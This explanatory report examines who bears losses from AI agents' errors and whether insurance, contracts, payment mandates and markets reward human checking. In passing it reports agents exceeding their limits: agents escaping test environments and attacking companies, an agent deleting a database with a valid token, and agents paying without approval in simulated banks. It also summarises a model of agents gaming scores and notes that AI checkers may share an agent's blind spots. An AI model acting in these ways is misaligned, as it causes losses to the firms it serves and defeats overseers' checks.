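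Insurers do enforce such requirements. In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), the insurer asked a US federal court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The customer agreed to the cancellation. After an attack, investigators can check whether software required the second proof, but they would have much more trouble finding out whether a clerk had read the bills.

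### What insurers have written so far

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard policy wording for US insurers. Since January 2026, it has offered them three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a summary by the insurance agents' trade association Big I, the broadest exclusion removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The second removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a firm's products and completed work.

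The products form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained system able to create content or responses. It makes no exception for output a person has checked. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's alert about the broadest form, warns that its wording may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. A builder whose engineer reviewed and approved an AI-drafted plan could therefore still lose cover if the structure injured someone.

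These exclusions make little difference to a firm whose agent pays bills. General liability insurance mostly covers injuries and physical damage, and the standard US form does not treat electronic data as tangible property. Even before 2026, it would not ordinarily have paid for a duplicate invoice or a deleted database. Firms have to look to cyber, crime or professional liability policies for those losses.

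The insurer Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for some of those other policies, including professional liability. Jones Day (2026) quotes it as excluding any loss "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that the exclusion extends to a firm's policies and procedures on AI and to the firm's failure to spot AI content from a third party. A claim that a firm supervised its agent badly would therefore not be covered either. The firm has a strong reason to prevent errors, but better supervision will not restore its cover.

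Nobody knows how widely insurers use the standard exclusions. A co-founder of Testudo, a new company that sells AI liability cover and would benefit from wide adoption, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, could not say how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects rapid adoption, but that some insurers may cover AI risks for an extra premium instead.

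Insurers may be covering AI without having priced it when their policies don't mention it. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from such policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a push to sell new products. If the estimate is roughly right, most insured firms pay the same premium whether or not anyone checks their agents.

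Cyber insurers are rewriting their policies, but mostly to settle what counts as an attack. Rooprai and Saini's Reuters article *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (August 2026) reported that Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing their wording after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked companies. One question is whether an autonomous agent fits a policy's definition of an attacker. Similarly, a policy that pays only for intrusions might not have covered the deletion of PocketOS's database, because the agent that deleted it used a valid access token and nobody broke in.

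Coverage disputes over AI agents that went beyond their instructions are still scarce. Dru Corfield, an associate at the firm SDV Fenchurch, said on 2 December that the firm had not yet seen one (Hughes, 2026, *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers*).

A person's approval of a payment can complicate an insurance claim. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters who had impersonated senior executives on video calls. Rosanes writes that insurers and policyholders would probably argue over whether such a transfer was voluntary or fraudulent. The insurer Chubb tells buyers to check whether AI-generated output counts as an "instruction" under a crime policy. A firm that has a clerk approve an agent's payments should ask its insurer both questions before a loss occurs.

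### Whether insurers ask about human approval

Insurers have begun to ask about AI, though rarely in detail. The owner of a British law firm told the Law Gazette that the renewal form for professional indemnity insurance asked about AI policies, risk plans and how staff were using the technology. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* reports that an application from Philadelphia Indemnity asks what percentage of revenue comes from AI software or services. An underwriter can use that figure to gauge how much AI a firm sells, but not to find out who checks it.

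The broker Alera Group advises that requiring human review of AI output makes a client more attractive to insurers, and Gallagher, another broker, recommends that law firms verify all AI-generated work before it leaves the firm. Neither says how much human review would change premiums. Chubb suggests that buyers ask what evidence of board oversight improves "underwriting outcomes", but doesn't answer the question itself.

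No insurer appears to have published a policy that requires human approval of an agent's actions as a condition of cover, an application form with a question about it, or a discount for it. Underwriters negotiate large policies individually, so private discounts may exist, but a small firm deciding whether to hire a reviewer can't count on getting one.

AIUC comes closest, with a standard for agents called AIUC-1. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, shows how the standard would apply to an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The evidence would include the settings that restrict the agent's tools, its transaction limits and a record of its tool calls. It would include human approval of sensitive actions only "where selected as a supplemental control".

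ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, secured the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the policy covers what those agents do for ElevenLabs' customers, and certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Testing the agent rather than a reviewer makes sense here because nobody can approve each sentence of a live phone call.

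Human approval may become less valuable to insurers as agents get faster. The broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Phil Dawson of the specialist insurer Armilla told TPI Media Group that the whole point of advanced AI is to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight". An insurer that agrees will want to know first about spending limits and undo windows, and about reviewers only for the few actions that wait for approval.

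### How cover can weaken the reason to check

Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. This is hard for an insurer to prevent when it cannot see how much care they take. Suppose the insurer with the $500 deductible offers a $40 discount to firms that log a human approval for every proposal. A firm can earn the discount with the $10 review or with a 50-cent glance that catches 13.6% of errors. The glance cuts the insurer's expected payout only from $90 to about $78, so the insurer loses $28 on each discount. Once it realises this, it will offer $12 at most, and the firm will still choose the glance.

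Past claims help an insurer tell whether a firm is reviewing its AI agents' actions. A busy firm that skips the review will have ten times as many errors, and the insurer will notice well before renewal. Claims are much less useful for judging the risk of rare disasters, since a careless firm may go years without one.

The insurer could instead inspect the checking itself, for example by testing reviewers with planted errors and tying the premium to the share they catch. Such tests cost money and annoy customers, so competition may discourage insurers from using them. Big I reports that Testudo's policy will involve no "invasive, time-consuming audits".

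Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, works out what is lost when an insurer does not look. In this model, a professional firm uses AI, and its clients cannot tell whether its staff can still catch the AI's mistakes. A capable firm can signal its skill by promising to pay damages for errors, because it expects to pay less often than an incapable one. But the promise is credible only up to the amount the firm and its insurer can pay. Bauer finds that the range of jobs over which the promise can separate capable firms from incapable ones is at most proportional to

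W + (1 + λ) × q × K,

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the amount the insurer can pay, λ is the insurer's markup and q is the chance that an audit reveals the firm's true ability. If the insurer never audits, q is zero and K drops out. Insurance then adds nothing to that range, however large the policy, because the capable and the incapable firm pay the same premium for it.

Auditing also affects how much a capable firm gains from signalling its skill. In Bauer's numerical scenario, the firm keeps 49% of that benefit if the insurer charges the whole profession one rate without auditing, and 97% under a full audit. These figures come from assumed values, not insurers' records. Bauer also assumes that an audit of training logs, drills and staffing can reveal whether people would catch an error, which is harder to establish than whether they attended a drill.

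*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report behind the 90% estimate, lists pricing and monitoring among eight things insurers need to build before they can cover agents at scale. It argues that insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

An insurer that does inspect may have reasons to be lenient. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor also chooses the auditor that collects the evidence. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that gave inflated ratings to paying clients before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses on any agent they wrongly certified. Rating agencies did not insure the bonds they rated, so the reply is partly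 convincing, but how convincing depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps rather than passing on to other insurers.

### What the vendor's contract leaves with the deployer

Software contracts commonly cap a vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose a firm pays $2,000 a month for an agent that sends $600,000 to the wrong account, and the money can't be recovered. Even if the vendor was entirely at fault, the cap limits what it owes to $24,000. The firm bears the other $576,000, or 96% of the loss.

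The cap gives the deployer a strong reason to check the agent's actions but gives the vendor little reason to improve the agent. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 such customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a loss this size, and could halve that chance by spending $500,000 on a better payment safeguard. Each year, the safeguard would prevent an average of $3 million in losses but save the vendor only $120,000 in liability. The vendor might still build it to keep its customers, if they can tell a safer agent from a riskier one.

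The deployer may also cap its liability. A bookkeeping firm that uses the agent for a client might limit its liability to the $60,000 a year it charges. If the client loses the $600,000, the bookkeeper pays $60,000 and could recover up to $24,000 from the vendor, which reduces its own loss to $36,000, or 6% of the total. For errors of this size, a check must prevent about $167 of harm to save the bookkeeper $10. The client bears 90% of the loss but usually has no access to the approval queue, so it would have to demand a check in the contract.

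Lawyers are less able to pass on the loss. Testudo told Insurance Insider in *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* that legal AI vendors transfer liability to the law firms that use their tools, and that plaintiffs do not name the vendors in negligence cases over AI output. The law firm takes on the liability when it reviews the output before anyone else receives it.

Since 2023, large AI companies have offered to indemnify business customers, meaning they pay for certain claims, if somebody sues over copyright in the AI's output. These indemnities don't cover a misdirected payment. Microsoft's version required customers to use its content filters and other guardrails, and a vendor could offer similar protection for an agent's actions on condition that the customer leaves the approval step on. Such promises seem rare, although the ElevenLabs policy shows that a vendor can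 insure what its agents do for customers.

Rosanes reports that without such a promise, the vendor may argue that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. If the customer had turned off the approval step, that would be the vendor's best evidence.

### Buying with and without a person present

Banks including NatWest and Bank of America have warned that shopping with AI agents could increase scams, fraud and data breaches (Howcroft, 2026, *Banks Warn AI Shopping Bots Raise Scam, Fraud and Data-Privacy Risks*). Card payments have traditionally relied on the cardholder deciding to make each purchase. When an agent does the shopping, Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps evidence of that decision in mandates, which are digital documents that the buyer signs with a cryptographic key, usually one stored on a phone.

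In the design Google published in September 2025, a buyer who is present tells the agent what to look for. Once the agent finds it, the merchant signs a cart that lists the items and the price, which commits the merchant to sell on those terms. The buyer then reviews and signs the final cart, creating a cart mandate. The card network and the buyer's bank receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and that the buyer was present. The bank may ask for more proof of identity before it approves or declines the payment.

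An agent that buys while the buyer is absent needs authorization in advance. A buyer who wants two concert tickets at up to $200 each, as soon as they go on sale, signs an intent mandate that describes the purchase, the price limit and when the permission expires. When the tickets go on sale, the agent buys them within those terms, and the payment mandate shows the bank that the buyer was absent. A merchant that doubts that the purchase matches what the buyer wanted can ask the buyer to confirm it.

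The cart mandate is a form of action approval, and the intent mandate is a form of plan approval. A signed mandate proves that somebody with the buyer's key accepted certain terms and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the buyer read them or was the person holding the phone. If the agent pays $250 for a ticket, the intent mandate shows that it exceeded its limit, but if it stays within the limit and pays $190 for a seat behind a pillar, the mandate counts against the buyer.

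The mandates are only evidence, and the law and the card networks' rules decide who bears the loss.

| Dispute over a card purchase made online | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used the card and nobody authenticated the buyer | Merchant |
| A thief used the card and passed the bank's authentication | Buyer's bank |
| The goods never arrived or did not match the description | Merchant |
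| The agent chose badly but stayed within its limits | Buyer, unless the merchant accepts a return |
| The agent went beyond its limits | Unsettled |

US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A buyer who signed an intent mandate gave the agent authority to buy within its limits, so the purchase of a bad seat within those limits is not unauthorised. If the agent exceeded a limit, the buyer can cite the mandate, but the merchant can argue that the agent had apparent authority.

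Debit cards and bank transfers come under a different US rule, Regulation E. It treats a payment as authorised if the consumer gave another person the means to make it and had not yet told the bank to stop payments by that person. It is unclear whether software counts as a person. In its warning about sharing login details with an agent, JPMorgan Chase assumes that it does, which favours the bank.

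EU law gives absent buyers more protection when they authorise a payment to a merchant without fixing the exact amount. Under the second Payment Services Directive, they can claim a refund within eight weeks if the merchant charged more than they could reasonably have expected. A merchant that wants to avoid such refunds has a reason to ask for fresh approval of the final price.

Merchants can ask the buyer's bank to authenticate an online buyer through 3-D Secure (the second row of the table), which may require a code or a fingerprint. Liability for fraud then generally moves from the merchant to the bank. If one $200 sale in 200 is fraudulent, this saves the merchant an average of $1 per sale. If 2% of genuine buyers give up at the extra step and each sale earns $30, asking costs an average of 60 cents per sale, so the merchant should ask. But if an agent makes the purchase at three in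 the morning, half the buyers might miss the request, and asking would cost $15 per sale.

Businesses have less protection from unauthorised payments than consumers do. In the US, if a business and its bank agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss from a transfer that passes the procedure, even if it never authorised the transfer. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a company that had declined its bank's offer of dual control, which requires a second employee to approve each transfer. Fraudsters stole $440,000 with one employee's login, and the company had to bear the loss. If a firm with dual control gives an AI agent both employees' logins, the agent can make and approve a transfer without anyone checking it.

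## Whether markets reward verified work

A firm that bears little of the harm from its agent's errors may still pay for human checks if customers pay more for checked work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that customers will increasingly pay for checking because AI is making work very cheap to produce while human checking stays slow and expensive.

### When a firm can afford to verify

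In their model, the cost of having a person verify a task is

c_H = w × t / S,

where w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time until an error would show, and S is the reviewer's stock of relevant experience. The wait matters because a reviewer who signs off a result stays answerable for it until the truth comes out. Experience offsets the wait, since an expert can often foresee a bad outcome. The firm can afford to verify the task only if c_H is below its budget, B, which is the most it would pay for safety on that task.

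Liability can change whether an invoice is worth checking. Suppose that a payment to the wrong account is discovered after 30 days, when the real supplier complains, and that the reviewer earns $60 an hour. The model has no natural unit for experience, so let S be 150, which makes the check cost $12. A check prevents an average of $90 of harm. If the firm bears a tenth of the harm, B is $9 and the firm pays the invoice without verifying it. If a court ruling makes the firm bear all of the harm, B rises to $90 and the check is worth its cost. The threshold is a share of about 13%.

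Liability does not have this effect on every task. If the agent made an equally costly mistake in a tax return and nobody noticed until an audit three years later, the formula would give a checking cost of $438, far above $90. Catalini and colleagues call this the "runaway risk zone", where an agent does the work cheaply, nobody can afford to verify it, and firms are tempted to use the agent anyway. A better reviewer might help, because doubling S halves the cost at a given wage. But experts charge more, and if the wage more than doubles, the check costs more.

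The formula is crude because it has no separate term for the time a reviewer spends checking, and it ties the cost to when an error would surface by itself. A clerk who phones the supplier can find an error in five minutes, before it would otherwise surface. The phone call can still fit the model as a way to shorten t, and Catalini and colleagues recommend better records and monitoring tools for that purpose.

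Catalini and colleagues have not calibrated the model to data, so it can show the direction of liability's or experience's effect on a firm, but not the size. Their claims about price premiums, insured outcomes and AI checkers come from extensions that they only sketch and promise to develop fully in a later version of the paper.

### Premiums and guarantees

Catalini and colleagues predict that output with credible proof of its origin will sell for more than identical output without it. The proof might be a tamper-evident log or a digital signature that records which model did the work and who approved it. Such proof saves the buyer some checking and lowers the risk of unexpected problems. They expect firms to be able to charge for labels such as "human-approved".

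In the starting case, the gains from such a label could be large. Suppose a bookkeeping firm sells payments prepared by an agent, and its clients bear the cost of any errors. Review costs the firm $10 per proposal and cuts a client's average loss from $100 to $10. Clients who can see that the review took place should be willing to pay up to $90 extra for it, so any premium between $10 and $90 leaves both sides better off.

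When clients can't see whether a bookkeeper did the review, one who skips it can still claim to have done it and save $10. If clients believe that half of the bookkeepers who claim to review really do, they will pay at most $45 extra. Honest and dishonest bookkeepers then receive the same $45, but the honest ones spend $10 more, so skipping the review is more profitable. As more bookkeepers stop reviewing, clients offer less, until nobody pays a premium and nobody reviews. Economists call this a lemons market, after the used-car trade, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay full price for a good one. Catalini and colleagues expect one to develop for agents' work if firms do not have to pay for the harm that work causes.

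Repeat business can prevent this if clients notice errors. The chance of at least one error in 100 payments is 87% without review and 18% if a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, so a client would soon have a fair idea whether its bookkeeper reviews payments. But a client may never notice that a contract lacks a useful clause or that a tax return missed a deduction. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) proposes that customers cannot easily confirm work that requires professional judgement, sometimes even after using it. The paper does not test this hypothesis, and it predicts that the problem will ease where better evaluation tools become available.

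A bookkeeper could instead promise to pay for any errors, as a capable firm does in Bauer's model. The client then doesn't need to see the review. Under this guarantee, a bookkeeper who skips the review expects to pay out $100 per proposal, while one who reviews spends $10 on the reviewer and expects to pay $10 for the remaining errors. The guarantee therefore gives the bookkeeper a financial reason to review, and the client should be willing to pay up to $100 extra for it.

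Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to compete on guarantees of this kind, selling what they call an "indemnified outcome" instead of access to an agent. They cite the insurance for ElevenLabs' voice agents as an early example. The price would include a charge for liability, which would be higher for tasks that are harder to verify. To succeed, a company would need enough capital to pay claims and good enough records of past failures to price the liability. They think this could leave the most demanding work to a few large firms.

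As with legal liability, a guarantee encourages checking only if the client can prove the error and the seller can pay. If a mistake in a tax return surfaces after three years, the bookkeeper may no longer be in business.

### An experiment with dishonest sellers

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested several remedies for hidden quality in a laboratory market with 936 students. A credence good is one whose buyer can't judge which version they need, such as a car repair or a medical treatment.

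Each buyer in the experiment had either a serious or a minor problem, with equal probability, and did not know which. A seller posted one price for a major treatment and another for a minor one. If the buyer accepted, the seller learned what the buyer needed, chose a treatment and charged for it. The major treatment cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem. The minor treatment cost 2 points and solved only the minor problem. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. Participants played 16 rounds and exchanged their points for money.

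The researchers switched four conditions on and off in every combination, which gave 16 versions of the market.

| Condition | What it changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The seller had to solve the buyer's problem | Trade rose from about half of the possible deals to over 80%, and efficiency from under 20% to over 80% |
| Verifiability | The seller could charge only for the treatment actually provided | No significant change in trade or efficiency |
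| Reputation | Buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before | Little effect |
| Competition | Buyers could choose among four sellers | Lower prices and as much trade as possible, but no gain in efficiency without liability |

Efficiency here means the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved. Competition increased the number of deals but not efficiency, because sellers still often provided a treatment that did not work.

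Standard theory had predicted that liability or verifiability alone would be enough. With neither, a selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The buyer then has a 50% chance of gaining 10 points, for an expected gain of 5, and will pay no more than 3. At that price the seller earns 1 point, less than the 1.6 for not trading, so the theory predicts that the market will collapse. It did not, partly because about a quarter of the sellers provided the right treatment in every round, even though they could have cheated.

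Verifiability should have protected buyers through prices. A seller who charges 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one earns 4 points either way, so the buyer can see that the seller has nothing to gain by providing the wrong one. Sellers seldom set such prices. Most made the minor treatment more profitable, for example by charging 6 and 8, and many then provided it to buyers who needed the major one. With verifiability but no liability, buyers with a serious problem got an inadequate treatment 60% of the time, compared with 53% when sellers faced neither rule.

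A log showing that a clerk spent ten minutes on an invoice is much like verifiability, because the client learns what it paid for but not whether the work was good enough. A promise to pay for errors is closer to liability. The experiment is therefore better evidence for guarantees than for "human-approved" labels.

Liability was also stronger in the experiment than it is in practice. The rules did not let a liable seller leave a problem unsolved, whereas a bookkeeper's client has to notice the error, prove it and collect the money. Sellers in the experiment also learned for free what each buyer needed. A bookkeeper has to pay a reviewer to find out whether a bill is genuine, which adds another temptation to skip the review.

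In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran one-round markets with the same costs and values, but had language models play some of the buyers and sellers. Liability again raised efficiency, but verifiability did not. Without liability, markets with only AI buyers and sellers produced no successful trades, because the sellers set aggressive prices and the buyers distrusted them. Human buyers were also generally less willing to approach an AI seller unless it was liable. The exception was a group of AI sellers that had data from earlier markets between people and had to charge for what they provided. They set the prices that theory recommends and attracted more buyers, but still often provided inadequate treatment.

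Erlei also let human sellers delegate their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. Many told it to maximise the total gains for buyer and seller instead of their own profit. When buyers could see the goal, they preferred these sellers to selfish ones, and the market became very efficient even without liability. The improvement disappeared when the goal was hidden. A client might therefore learn more from an agent's instructions than from a record of who approved its work. But the client would need some way to confirm that the agent really runs on those instructions, because a bookkeeper could not guarantee this as the experimenter could.

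### What buyers have paid for human involvement

Catalini and colleagues support their predicted premium with theory rather than price data. The nearest experimental evidence is about work that people designed, which differs from work they reviewed. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran three studies with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and an AI designed other games on its own. Other participants, and in the first study the designers themselves, then stated how much of their own money they would pay to play a game instead of a basic version.

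In the first study, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for a game designed by the AI and 37 cents for one designed by a person. Games by professionals such as graphic designers and game developers did better than those by amateurs, but worse than the AI's.

The researchers told some buyers who had designed each game. If buyers valued human involvement for its own sake, the AI's advantage should have been smaller among those who were told. Across the studies, that advantage was 6.8 cents among buyers who did not know and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third study, buyers who were not told could not distinguish the two kinds of game. They gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being made by a person, and the human designers' games a 58% chance.

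This finding counts against the idea that customers will pay extra just because a person took part, but it provides little evidence about whether they will pay for protection against hidden errors. Buyers tried each game before naming a price, so they already knew whether it was good, and they risked at most a minute of boredom. A bookkeeping client can't try the service in the same way and could lose thousands of dollars.

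Evidence for a verification premium is therefore thin. Translation would offer a more direct test, since agencies sell machine translations both with and without a human edit. The edited version will cost more because it includes the editor's pay, so a study would need to measure whether customers pay more than the editing costs, and whether they pay that premium to agencies whose editors are no better than the machine.

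### Whether firms check too little

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms verify too little when they bear only part of the harm, partly because they have less to lose. They add that one firm's checking also benefits others by producing tools, precedents and knowledge about how agents fail, most of which the firm cannot charge for.

In their sketch, a firm increases its checking until the cost of a little more equals the harm to society it would prevent, multiplied by the share of that harm the firm bears. If the cost of each additional unit of checking rises in proportion to the checking already done, and each unit prevents the same amount of harm, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm will do a tenth of the ideal amount of checking, and a firm that bears none will do none.

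The derivation is loose because it assumes a market of countless firms, each too small to affect the total amount of checking, yet has each firm account for its own effect on that total. In such a market, a selfish firm would contribute nothing to the shared knowledge even if fully liable, so the shortfall could be worse than the formula implies.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a less one-sided conclusion. Pinter models agents that split their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises their own score, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes the unauthorised task less rewarding.

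If every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise. Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable, so each firm gains less than it expected. If agents' misbehaviour doesn't raise the risk of a loss that hits all firms, firms will buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. If it does, extra verification also lowers that shared risk, which may or may not outweigh the wage effect. Whenever the shared risk exists in the model, it helps if firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification, because agents misbehave less and useful output hardly changes.

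Catalini and colleagues take wages as given, while Pinter lets them adjust. Pinter's result is a reason not to assume that more verification is always better for society. But wages rise only if much of the economy changes its behaviour at once, so the result doesn't imply that a single bookkeeper is checking clients' payments too carefully.

### Whether competition pushes the reviewer out

Even a firm whose customers want checked work may abandon human review if its rivals are faster and cheaper without it. Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a reason competition might not have this effect. He proposes an "open agency", in which different AI systems generate plans, criticise them, carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and monitor the results.

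Large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug take many skills over a long period. Organisations already separate planning, choosing, acting and auditing in these projects because the work and the need for accountability require it. Drexler argues that merging these roles into one opaque system would be expensive and would only appear simpler. If he is right, a profit-seeking firm will keep the roles separate out of self-interest, and a person can choose between plans at a point where the work has to pause anyway. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be efficient for narrow, fast tasks such as driving a car.

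The strongest objection, which Drexler acknowledges, is that a capable AI could fill any of the roles his proposal describes. In a follow-up, *Role Architectures*, he calls choosing "a human function", but the benefits of separating the roles do not depend on a person doing the choosing. He also points out that cross-checks between AI systems require computing time instead of salaries, which gives firms a reason to use AI for those too. An accounts department could still separate preparing a payment from approving it, but replace both employees with agents. Drexler's argument gives good grounds to expect firms to keep verifying complex work, but weaker grounds to expect people to do it.

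Catalini and colleagues call the arrangement with a human in the loop "dynamically unstable". A firm can add agents as fast as it can buy computing power, but a good reviewer takes years to train. Automation may also reduce the supply of good reviewers, because people learn to spot errors by doing routine work themselves. In the model, a reviewer's experience settles at

S = (routine work + deliberate practice) / rate of forgetting.

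If automation halves the routine work and nobody does deliberate practice, S eventually halves and the cost of each check doubles, so the $12 invoice check costs $24. Reviewers also speed up their own replacement, since each correction can become training data for the next system.

Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI automates workers' tasks instead of assisting with them. The pattern is consistent with fewer people learning the trade, but it does not yet show a shortage of competent reviewers.

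The main weakness in the argument is that a higher cost per check need not end human checking. A firm that bears all of the loss in the starting case would still pay $24 to prevent $90 of harm. If firms give agents more valuable tasks, the budget for each check should also grow. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), on the economics of AI-written software, predicts that companies short of reviewers will automate low-risk checks and reserve people's attention for high-risk ones. The number of human approvals could then fall sharply without weakening the most important checks.

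Deliberate practice can also replace lost routine work, as the formula implies. A firm might have junior clerks work through simulated invoices with known errors. Catalini and colleagues favour such training but want governments to help fund it, because they doubt that the market will provide enough. A firm that pays to train a clerk loses its investment if the clerk moves to a rival, and it may prefer to hire people others have trained.

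John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts that competition will push companies to give AI more authority, because AI-run firms could decide and act much faster. In a talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he suggests building capable AI systems so that they must get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, not just click "OK", so the AI might first have to teach them the background and then quiz them.

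The cost of this rule depends on what counts as consequential. A briefing that takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour adds only $120 to the cost of a $500,000 contract, but an agent that needs forty such approvals a day would occupy ten people full time. Delay could matter more than wages when a rival's agent can close the same deal in minutes.

Schulman expects strong pressure to drop the rule because it slows things down. He thinks a more serious flaw is that regulators might use such rules to stop AI from doing work it does well, and compares this with New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. A firm that adopts the rule alone loses business to firms that don't, so the rule is likely to last only if a law or an industry-wide standard imposes it on every firm. But a law would bring in the regulators Schulman worries about.

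Another problem with the quiz is that the reviewer learns about the case from the system under review. If the agent mistakenly reports that the goods arrived, the reviewer can answer every question correctly and still approve the bill. The quiz protects against inattention, but to catch mistakes like this, the reviewer also needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the warehouse's records. Schulman would also have the AI enforce the limit on itself, which is risky because current agents sometimes pay without valid approval, as they did in Rupawalla's simulated banks.

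### When AI checks the work of AI

Firms may replace human reviewers with AI simply because it can verify work more cheaply. In one extension of their model, Catalini and colleagues let a firm choose the cheaper of a human check and an AI check, and the cost of the AI check falls as computing power grows. Verifying the tax return might then cost a few cents instead of $438, and a task that no firm could previously afford to check would appear safe.

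AI checks add to the cost of a run, though. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a run cost 2.1 to 3.9 times as much in total when an AI verified every step. The cost was highest when the agent checked itself and lowest when a small separate model did the checking. It came close to the cost of an unchecked run only if the agent called the verifier rarely or if the checks shortened the job enough. Still, if an unchecked run costs 50 cents, checking every step adds between 55 cents and $1.45, much less than a $10 human review.

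Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checker may share the agent's blind spots. In the starting case, 1,000 proposals contain 20 errors that would cost $100,000 in total. A checker that catches 90% of them leaves two, which cost $10,000. But if 30% of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the agent and checker share, the checker could miss all six of those. If it still catches 90% of the other 14, an average of 7.4 errors remain, and they cost $37,000.

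Adding a second checker of the same kind barely helps. If the checkers' errors were independent, two checkers would leave only 0.2 errors per 1,000 proposals. Because they share a misunderstanding, they leave 6.1, and adding more checkers would never reduce that below six. The firm might not realise this, because both checkers would approve the six bad proposals and their agreement would look reassuring.

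Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors are a severe problem instead of measuring them. Their model scores how closely agents follow people's intentions on a scale from 0 to 1. The score settles at

T / (T + k × D),

where T is the human time devoted to oversight, D is the tendency of agents to drift from those intentions, and k is the penalty for shared errors. If T is 0.5 and D is 0.1, the score is 0.83 when k is 1 and 0.33 when k is 10. Catalini and colleagues assume that k is much larger than 1. If it were close to 1, shared errors would do little damage in the model and AI checking would look much more attractive.

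Some evidence suggests that models check their own work poorly. Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra's errors mostly recurred on the same few questions, so asking it again would have exposed few of them. This does not show how often two different models make the same mistake. A firm could find out by giving the agent and a different model acting as checker the same sample of real cases, establishing the right answers independently, and counting how often the checker misses the agent's errors. Errors that people invent for a test may be easier to catch, because neither model would have made them.

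Drexler recommends having diverse and independent systems evaluate plans, and Catalini and colleagues advise using models from different developers for verification. However, models from different developers may have learned from much of the same data, so using them does not guarantee independent judgement.

Giving a checker different evidence from the agent is a better safeguard than giving it a different model. If an agent and a checker read the same forged invoice, both may accept it, even if they are different models. A checker that compares the invoice's bank details with those on file can catch the fraud, even if it runs on the same model as the agent. An automated check with access to the warehouse's records can do better than a clerk who reads only the agent's summary. A person has the clearest advantage when the evidence is not in any database, for example when someone has to phone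 the supplier and judge whether the answer makes sense.

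## Why reviewers stop paying attention and what incentives change that

A firm may want its clerk to phone the supplier before approving a bill, but the manager sees only the approval. If the AI agent is nearly always right, a clerk who never phones gets almost the same results as one who always does. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School find that the more reliable the AI is, the more a firm has to pay to keep a person checking it.

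### The bonus that careful review requires

Suppose careful review costs the reviewer k. This is a personal cost, in concentration and tedium, separate from the wages the firm pays for the reviewer's time. The agent makes an error with probability p, and the firm pays a bonus b for every proposal that turns out correct. A careful reviewer catches every error, always receives the bonus and is left with b − k. A careless one approves everything and receives the bonus only when the agent was right, which is worth (1 − p) × b on average. Care is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

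b − k ≥ (1 − p) × b,

which simplifies to

b ≥ k / p.

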